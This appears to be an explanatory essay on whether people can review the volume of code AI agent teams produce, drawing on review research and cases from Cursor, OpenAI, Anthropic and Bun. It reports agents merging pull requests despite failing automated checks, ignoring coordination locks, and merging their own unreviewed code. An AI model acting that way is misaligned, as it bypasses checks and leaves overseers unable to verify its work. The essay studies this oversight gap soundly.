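# Can people review large software changes made by teams of AI agents?

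## What is code review for, and how much can one person read?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program. Software companies and open-source projects use it to decide which changes may enter a codebase, the files that make up a program. Review works only if one person can read what another has written in a reasonable time, and AI agents put that condition in doubt. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a test runner; an agent team is several agents working on one task or codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Most research on the limits of reviewing predates this problem and covers people reading mostly short changes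 written by other people, so applying its numbers to agent teams is extrapolation.

### How a change reaches a shared codebase

Suppose a developer wants to fix an online shop whose checkout breaks when the payment service fails to respond. She edits her own copy of the files so that the program tries the payment three times before giving up. The version control system, which stores every past state of the codebase, compares her copy with the shared one and produces a diff, a list of the lines her change adds and removes. She opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase, and writes a few sentences describing it. One or more colleagues read the diff and attach comments to particular lines. She replies or revises the code, and they look again until a reviewer is satisfied and approves the change. The change is then merged into the shared codebase, and everyone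 else's work builds on it from then on.

Programs check the change alongside people. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes this process in the review tool Gerrit. Reviewers score a change for or against. Separate verifiers, often automated, run tests to confirm that the change does what its author claims and doesn't break anything that worked before. Each project sets its own threshold, such as one positive score from a reviewer and one from a verifier, and Gerrit merges the change once the scores meet it.

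Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval shows that someone with authority performed an action, but not what that person understood. A colleague who spent an hour on the checkout fix and one who approved it after ten seconds leave the same record.

### Why people review

The original purpose of code review was to find faults. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. The meetings were hard to arrange, and most organisations have since moved to a lighter kind of review, in which people comment through a tool at different times.

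Code review has gained more purposes over time. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 developers and testers to rank their reasons for reviewing. Finding defects ranked first for 44% of them, and 39% put code improvement first, which means making code more readable and consistent or removing dead code, without changing the program's behaviour. Smaller groups ranked spreading understanding first, because reviewers learn parts of the codebase they did not write and the team finds out what is about to change. Others named shared ownership, meaning that a second person knows the code and feels some responsibility for it. Managers also wanted to prevent anyone from changing the program in secret.

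Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, interviewed the early employee who introduced code review at Google. The employee was glad if reviewers found bugs, but mainly wanted to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and to make sure that more than one person knew each part.

A team can achieve one of these purposes without another. Automated tests can catch a fault in code that nobody has read, but nobody knows how that code works even after the tests pass.

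People also use review to explain their design rationale, meaning the reasons for a design, including the alternatives the author rejected. The developer at the online shop may have considered putting failed payments in a queue and trying again overnight, then dropped the idea because customers would leave without knowing whether they had paid. Her diff contains the three attempts but not the queue. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier work at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that review discussions consisted mainly of explaining such reasons.

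### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird then compared these hopes with what reviewers wrote. They drew 200 discussion threads at random from Microsoft's review tool and sorted the 570 comments in them into nine categories. Code improvements were the most common, at 29%. Comments about understanding, such as questions about why the author had made a change, came second. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14%). Of those, 65 concerned small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, and only five concerned security. Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported a similar figure, also from Microsoft. About 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half dealt with how easy the code would be to maintain.

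The title of that second paper is stronger than the percentages justify, because they measure the share of comments that are about defects, not the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who finds the only bug in a change and also makes six remarks about naming has caught every defect, but only one of the seven comments is about a defect. The blog Entropic Thoughts, replying to Czerwonka and colleagues, cites a 2003 book on software management for the estimate that review finds 60% more defects for 15% more time. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, so they left out every change that a reviewer approved without comment.

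Their interviews are better evidence of a weakness than their percentages are. Developers told them that some reviewers looked for formatting mistakes because those were easy to find, and that the hardest part of reviewing was understanding why the author had made the change. Survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, well ahead of improving code, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the codebase, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it.

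McIntosh and colleagues tested whether code review reduces the faults that reach users in three open-source projects, the application framework Qt and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They then fitted a regression whose explanatory variables included measures of review, the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. Coverage, the proportion of changes that went through review, explained little by itself. Of the 254 components of Qt 5.0 with defects after release, 222 had had every change reviewed. Participation in reviews seemed to matter more. The regression estimate was five additional defects for components where at least 84% of changes had been approved only by the people who wrote them, and at least two for components where more than 71% of changes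 had passed without discussion.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reran the analysis on the same Qt data and repeated it on Google's Chrome browser, and the result did not replicate well. Many of the variables rise and fall together, so the apparent effect of review depended on which ones the model included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, which maps which variables depend on which, and found no direct link from review to later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had defects, and those earlier defects predicted the new ones. McIntosh, whom they consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures.

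These findings don't show that review is useless, because the projects studied had little unreviewed code for comparison. Qt's developers had reviewed 10,003 of the 10,163 changes behind version 5.0, and Chrome requires review of every change. The studies therefore don't show what would happen if a team stopped reading changes altogether.

### How fast a person can review

The usual source on reading speed is a study that SmartBear, a company that sells review software, finished at Cisco in May 2006. SmartBear summarized it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software, and SmartBear's tool collected data on 2,500 reviews. The company judged reviewers' effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects they found per thousand lines. Density dropped steeply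 in reviews of more than 200 lines, and SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at once. It also advised people to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after about an hour. It concluded that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code.

These limits are better known than they are supported. The summary leaves out the statistical methods and the experimental controls, and refers the reader to a book that SmartBear gives away. A blogger who went through the relevant chapter, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, drew out several problems:

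- SmartBear did not fully trust the defect counts in its own tool, so it took 300 of the 2,500 reviews and counted again from the discussions.
- A "defect" was any alteration that would not have happened without the review, which could include a better variable name.
- In 61% of the sampled reviews, reviewers found no defects.
- Different reviewers took widely different times over the same code.
- There was no control group.

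The chapter also reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly steady rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. If so, they will find fewer defects per line in larger changes unless they spend proportionally longer on them. The drop after 200 lines may therefore reflect how long reviewers were willing to spend as much as how much they could understand.

A stricter limit has better evidence, though for a narrower kind of work. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied the effect of review rate in two sets of 371 and 246 programs, controlling for several other influences on quality. The programs came from the personal software process, a training method in which developers check their own work. McIntosh and colleagues took from this study the rule that quality suffers when people review more than 200 lines an hour. Neither Kemerer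 and Paulk nor SmartBear assigned reading speeds at random, so part of the pattern could come from the kind of code that people read slowly. A range of 200 to 500 lines an hour is a fair rule of thumb rather than a measured constant.

Even a loose rule of thumb is enough to show that one person would need years to review a million lines of code, a size some agent projects have reached. At 400 lines an hour, the review would take 2,500 hours, or about six years at eight hours a week. Eight hours is realistic because the median respondent to Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey reported reviewing code for six to ten hours a week. However, Sadowski and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 hours at Google in 2016.

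| Lines read per hour | Hours for a million lines | Years at 8 hours a week | Years at 3.2 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 12 | 30 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 6 |

The bottom row uses the speed at which SmartBear no longer believed that reviewers were reading the code. Adding reviewers would shorten the time needed. Fifty reviewers at 400 lines an hour would finish in a little over six weeks, but each would have read only a fiftieth of the code, and they might miss a fault in how two parts interact because nobody had read both. The calculation also counts only the changed lines, and one of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more than the change itself.

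Before agents, projects kept changes small enough to review. Sadowski and colleagues found a median of 24 modified lines among about nine million changes at Google between 2014 and 2016. About 90% of the changes touched fewer than ten files. The median change had one reviewer, and the whole process took under four hours. Typical changes were larger at the chipmaker AMD (44 lines) and the telecommunications firm Lucent (263 lines), but still within what SmartBear thought a person could read in an hour.

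### What makes a change reviewable

Two changes of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to review. Reviewability is how well a person with limited time can understand an artifact (the finished product of some work, such as a codebase or a change to it) and judge whether to accept it. In *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review*, Ram, Sawant and colleagues (2018) studied what affects reviewability, using 43 academic and practitioners' sources, interviews with ten developers, and ratings that 35 developers gave to 98 real changes. They found that a change's description, its size and a coherent history of commits (the saved steps that make up a change) all mattered. In one of their examples, a contributor to the testing tool Mockito had mixed three unrelated fixes and left in several temporary steps, which made the change needlessly hard to review. The maintainers asked for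 a cleaner history and separate pull requests, and eventually accepted the change.

The size of a change is the easiest factor to measure. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments began to fall noticeably once a review reached 20 changed files. The Mockito contribution lacked order. A reader can follow a long change if each step does one thing and builds on the step before.

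A reviewer who knows what a change is for can check the code against that purpose, but an author's explanation can also make the reviewer less careful. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. SmartBear considered whether authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking. After reading 300 such reviews, it chose the first explanation, because reviewers still argued with the notes and raised points about other parts of the code. The blogger leaned towards the second and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, which the chapter does not report. The question is still open, and it matters for any plan to have agents explain their own changes.

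Evidence of testing saves the reviewer from checking by eye what a machine can check, provided the tests cover the behaviour in question. Finally, the reviewer needs a person who can answer questions. Microsoft's reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk to the author face to face, because finding out what a change was for took too long through written comments. The developer at the online shop could explain in a minute why she had decided against the queue. If an agent team had made the same fix without recording its reasons, a reviewer would have to reconstruct them from the code.

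## How do teams of agents produce changes that nobody has read?

To write a large program, a team of agents splits the work into tasks small enough for one agent, and many agents work at once. Each agent sees its own task and some of the code, and the changes reach the shared codebase faster than anyone could read them. One of the best-documented attempts comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin, the engineer who ran the attempt, described hundreds of agents working on a web browser for close to a week and writing over a million lines of code. Cursor built the browser to test the agents, not for outsiders to use.

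### How Cursor organised its agents

At first Lin gave all the agents the same role. They shared a file where each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and lock it so that no other agent took it. Agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. A version without locks was sturdier, but no agent took responsibility for the hard problems, and all of them made small, safe changes.

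Cursor then separated the roles. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer post, Lin set out the design that the company settled on:

1. A person writes the instructions.
2. A planner agent studies the codebase and divides the goal into tasks. It writes no code. If part of the goal is large, it starts another planner for that part, which can start planners of its own.
3. Each worker agent takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the codebase. It doesn't communicate with other workers and knows nothing of the larger plan.
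4. The worker adds its changes to the shared branch, the version of the code that all the agents build on. It also sends the planner a handoff note covering what it did, what it found and what worries it has.
5. The planner reads the note, fetches the latest code and creates more tasks.

In the January version, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. According to Lin's longer post, Cursor removed the judge before the final design because the agents had proved reasonably good at finishing what they started.

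People take part only in the first step. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview by the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that people can stop the system while it runs but can't steer it. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine.

Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the work and merged it. The integrator was the only reader that saw every change, but it could not keep up, and hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin therefore removed it.

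Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because a single typo could halt all work while many agents tried to fix it. He accepted a small, steady rate of errors instead, and recommended a clean-up pass before any release. The agents then reached a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. They can't have kept that up for long, because the whole project had nearly 30,000 commits when Willison spoke to Lin, which averages fewer than 200 an hour even if the agents made them all in a single week.

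### What outside developers found in the browser

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from its published code and failed. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reports 34 errors that stopped the code from compiling into a working program. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor's agents had merged recent pull requests even though the automated checks were failing.

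The agents probably did run the compiler, though the blogger guessed that they never had. The activity log that Lin showed Willison a week later includes compiler checks, and Lin had chosen to tolerate broken commits. But the criticism of the announcement holds, because Cursor had published a screenshot and a million lines of code without identifying a version that worked. Cursor soon added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running, as he described in a January 2026 post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages were legible and mostly correct, with a few obvious glitches. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

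Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the browser's code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its parts depend heavily on one another. The firm estimated that a typical change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, and the tool measures how code is structured, not whether pages display properly.

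Gregory Terzian, who works on the browser engine Servo, found a fault that such a tool would miss. A browser works through a queue of tasks, and after each one it must run any small follow-up jobs the task created. The repository's notes on its rendering loop described redrawing the page as something other than a normal task. Terzian, commenting as polyglotfacto, pointed out that the web standard defines redrawing as a normal task, so the follow-up jobs must run after it too. The agents had the standard in their codebase and had written a confident explanation of it, which a reviewer without Terzian's knowledge would have had little reason to doubt. Terzian wanted human experts to decide the architecture and review the work at intervals, and did not accept a judge agent as a substitute.

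The size of Cursor's browser was partly a choice. The same blogger then built a browser with a single agent in three days, and Willison reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that it came to 20,000 lines. It does less than Cursor's, but one person reading 400 lines an hour could read all of it in about 50 hours.

Cursor also used its agents on its own editor, which people rely on. Lin described agents moving the editor from the Solid user-interface framework to React. They worked for over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests and early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Reading only the added lines at 400 an hour would take about 665 hours.

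### Two other ways to run a team

A project at OpenAI produced about as much code as Cursor's browser, but over five months and in much smaller pieces. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Lopopolo described how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. An engineer described a task, and an agent did the work, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until the reviewers were satisfied. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own.

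The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Dividing the final million lines evenly among them gives about 670 lines each. At the reported rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day, which would take nearly six hours at 400 lines an hour. Code can therefore go unread even when a person could read any one change in under two hours.

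Lopopolo reported that the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the codebase, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, but Lopopolo doesn't know how coherent its architecture will stay over several years.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler in early 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The project had no planner, so each agent usually picked the most obvious next problem and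 claimed it by adding a small text file to the codebase.

Working in parallel went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was one huge task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, leaving each agent a different set of files in which to look for faults.

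Tests checked the code in place of a human reader, and Carlini spent most of his effort on them and the rest of the agents' environment. The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but it can't replace an ordinary compiler, and towards the end new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

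### A million lines in software that people use

Unlike the projects in these accounts, a widely used product called Bun received a single million-line change in May 2026. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic had bought it the previous December. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Sumner, explains how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

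Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 agents at a time on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two more looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. Agents then worked through thousands of compiler errors and failing tests in the same way. Anderson noted in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (2026) that Sumner merged the code only days after saying it would very probably be thrown out. The merge came 11 days after the work began and added 1,009,272 lines.

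Sumner says AI reviewers examined every line of the initial translation. He read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the translation and the original. He also compared "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He gave no percentage, but at 400 lines an hour for twelve hours a day, he would have covered about 5% of the code before merging. He knew the original well, so he could have gone faster. Before the merge, he also confirmed that the existing tests, which make about a million checks, were actually running.

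Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) objected that no human had fully read the project's 6,755 commits, and that an engineer investigating a strange bug six months later would face a system nobody had ever understood. Sumner answers that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust, because the agents kept the old design. That is a good answer about the design, but most of the 19 regressions (things that used to work and stopped) came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a debugging check. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version that users get. Someone who knew the Zig code well could easily have missed the difference.

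Sumner's team fixed all 19. Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, ran on the new version from 17 June, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, thought a project like this needs an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*). Fortune (2026) called Sumner the best possible human in the loop.

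### Where the reasons go

Bun's agents followed a design that people had worked out. When agents make the design decisions themselves, the reasons can be lost before a reviewer sees the code. Suppose a team organised like Cursor's has to fix the online shop's checkout.

Like the developer in the earlier example, the planner rejects an overnight queue because it would leave customers unsure, and settles on three attempts. But if a payment goes through and only the reply gets lost, trying again could charge the customer twice. The planner therefore gives all three attempts the same reference number, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. It assigns the retries to worker A and the reference number to worker B, and tells B that the number prevents double charges.

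Worker B finds that the payment service keeps a reference number for only 60 seconds, and says so in its handoff note. The planner gives worker A a second task, which is to stop retrying after 50 seconds. Worker A does this and describes the commit as "Limit total retry time to 50 seconds".

| Part of the decision | Planner's reasoning | Task prompts | Handoff notes | Commit text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
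| Try three times | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use one reference number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The number prevents double charges | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop after 50 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The service forgets the number after 60 seconds | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A queue would leave customers unsure | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A reviewer who opens the final diff sees working code with three attempts, a reference number and a 50-second limit. The diff doesn't show that raising the limit to 90 seconds could charge customers twice. Worker A couldn't explain the limit either, because the planner never passed on the reason.

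Real systems do keep some of this material. Cursor logged every agent message and could replay the sessions, according to Lin. But the logs are separate from the code, and the project used trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so reading the logs would take even longer than reading the code. Some reasoning is also lost during the run, because Lin had agents summarise their history when it grew too long and rewrite their working notes instead of adding to them.

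Two decisions in the browser project show that the public can learn the reason for a decision by luck. JavaScript was off during the demonstration to Willison because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine that runs it. The project also included QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, although the agents were supposed to write their own. Lin recalled an agent mentioning that it needed something to use until the other agents had finished. Willison's readers learned this because he asked and Lin happened to remember.

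Writing a reason into the code isn't always enough. One agent on the Bun project set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, and noted in a comment that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it before the merge, and Sumner reported that real projects hit the lower limit and crashed.

OpenAI's team did the most to keep the reasons for changes where a reviewer could find them. For complex work, agents wrote plans with logs of their progress and decisions, and the team stored these in the codebase. Lopopolo wanted them there because an agent starting a new task can't see a chat thread or what an engineer knows, so it can use only what is in the codebase. Human reviewers can read the same logs, but agents write them, and Terzian's browser example shows that an agent's explanation can be wrong.

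### Failures that pull requests don't show

Some problems in an agent team never appear in a pull request. If two agents do the same task and one abandons its version, a reviewer sees only the other version. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), Sarkar studied these collisions using grite, a tool he built that keeps a shared log of which agent claimed, changed or finished each task. He compared three arrangements with up to 32 agents. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, an agent had to lock a task before starting it. In the third, agents also checked the log and skipped tasks that another agent had finished.

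| 32 agents | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared log | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone did little to prevent duplicate work because they only stop two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent finishes and releases the lock, another can do the task again.

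The fall from 78% to 0% is less impressive than it sounds, because Sarkar programmed the agents in the third arrangement to skip finished work, which guaranteed a result at or near zero. The agents were also simple programs drawing from a list of abstract tasks, not language models writing code. The experiment shows what a shared log can do if every agent obeys it, but Cursor's agents often didn't obey their locks, and grite can't force agents to obey its own. Sarkar left tests with real agents for future work.

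His account of what pull requests leave out doesn't depend on those numbers. The pull-request history doesn't show when one agent overwrites another's entry in the task records or repeatedly fails to lock a task. It shows duplicated work only in part, because when two agents race to finish a task, it includes only the winner's work. A log like grite's would let a reviewer see these collisions, but it records actions, so it wouldn't explain why the planner in the online shop chose 50 seconds.

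Experiments with language models suggest that coordination gets harder as teams grow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents each built a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

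Newer models merged most of their pull requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so by hardly working together, with each agent keeping mostly to its own files. A team can therefore have a high merge rate even if nobody has checked how the parts fit together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their work and shared files with other agents.

Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, had little effect in Anthropic's experiment, whereas separate roles had solved most of Cursor's coordination problems. This may be because Cursor built the roles into the software that ran the agents, while Anthropic only described them in the prompt. The agents also tended to make the same choices as each other. In an early run, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop".

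## How far has code output outrun the people who review it?

If a team can review 50 pull requests a day and its developers open 60, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 20 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting, which would take the reviewers four days to clear even if nobody opened any more. Delays begin before a team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval, in days, is 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals). For a team that can review 50 a day, the average is a tenth of a day when 40 arrive daily and a full day when 49 do.

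A team with a growing review backlog can add reviewers, review less deeply, automate some of the reviewing, or slow down the developers writing the code. When people write all the code, review capacity partly keeps up with output, because developers usually review each other's work and hiring more of them also adds reviewers. AI tools raise each developer's output without adding reviewers.

The best measurements of this imbalance come from developers who use AI tools and submit the results themselves, not from agent teams.

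### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company over 28 months, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. By the end of the study, it was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

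To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once. Simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because the developers who took it up early were already more productive than their coworkers. This part of the analysis used the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

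The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, a developer's own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 46% at April's level of use, including about 12% as soon as they start using it. The rest of the rise was shared by all developers and may have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

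Across the company, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The number of active developers also grew by a factor of about 1.5, which means reviewers kept pace with hiring but not with the extra output per person.

The company relied mainly on automation to close the gap. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, those without a written comment, stayed at around half.

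Percentages of a growing total can mislead, so it helps to turn them into counts. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026:

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages whose starting months may differ slightly. They show that people commented on more changes than before. There were more reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. But about nine times as many changes as before received no human review. Some of the changes approved without comment may have been read carefully.

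The company's developers may still have been able to read all the code they produced. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken 13 hours in early 2025 and 31 hours in April 2026. If the developers had shared the later workload evenly, each would have reviewed code for about seven hours a week, which is within the six to ten hours that the median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reported. This estimate leaves out the time needed to read surrounding code and discuss changes.

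The delays fit the queue model. He and colleagues measured the time from a change's first commit until someone merged or closed it. The 90th percentile rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that a person had commented on, however, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes were bypassing human reviewers, some of them through automatic approval.

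### What merge and revert rates can detect

Fewer human reviews might be harmless if quality held up, and by two common measures it did. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it can't rule out slower damage.

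The merge rate is weak evidence because more faulty changes merge if reviewers become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Sumner's team repaired the 19 regressions in Bun and kept the million-line change that had caused them, so a count of reverts would have missed them. The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were up 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times.

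He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging a change with the AI label, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one without it. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which a faulty change would not explain. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from zero. The test did not count fixes by other people, and the researchers had no data on which files each fix touched.

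Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Without the company's issue tracker, where staff record known faults, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code. None of these measures would reveal a security hole nobody had exploited yet, or code that was gradually becoming harder to change.

### From lines of code to releases

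If review or some later step limits production, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used the developers' public activity and usage records from Microsoft, which owns the site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

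They studied autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises in real time, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request. For interactive agents, they found these increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
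| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain gets through depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

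Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output in producing the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is one half, for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

A June 2026 post on the blog Muratbuffalo, also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, restates the argument more simply using Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. For example, if writing code is a fifth of the work behind a release, writing it eight times faster raises the number of releases by about 21%, close to the 20% in the table.

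People quote several pairs of numbers from this research, all from the May 2026 version. The 741% and 20% describe interactive agents alone. The abstract gives 180% more commits and 30% more releases, summed over all three kinds of tool. A chart shows total lines of code at 17.3 times the original level. The 180% and 30% are not quite comparable, because autonomous agents add to the commits but, by construction, nothing to the releases. Without autonomous agents, commits rise by about 145%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

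Most of the gain disappears before anyone else reviews the code. With interactive agents, it has already fallen from 741% to 65% by the time the developer opens a pull request. Some of this drop may come from wordier code or from the time the developer spends checking the agent's work. Review by colleagues can explain only the later losses, and none of the six measures isolates its effect. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, quality testing, legal compliance and release procedures were what delayed shipping all along. Demirer and colleagues have good evidence that human work limits output, but much less evidence that code review is the part that limits it.

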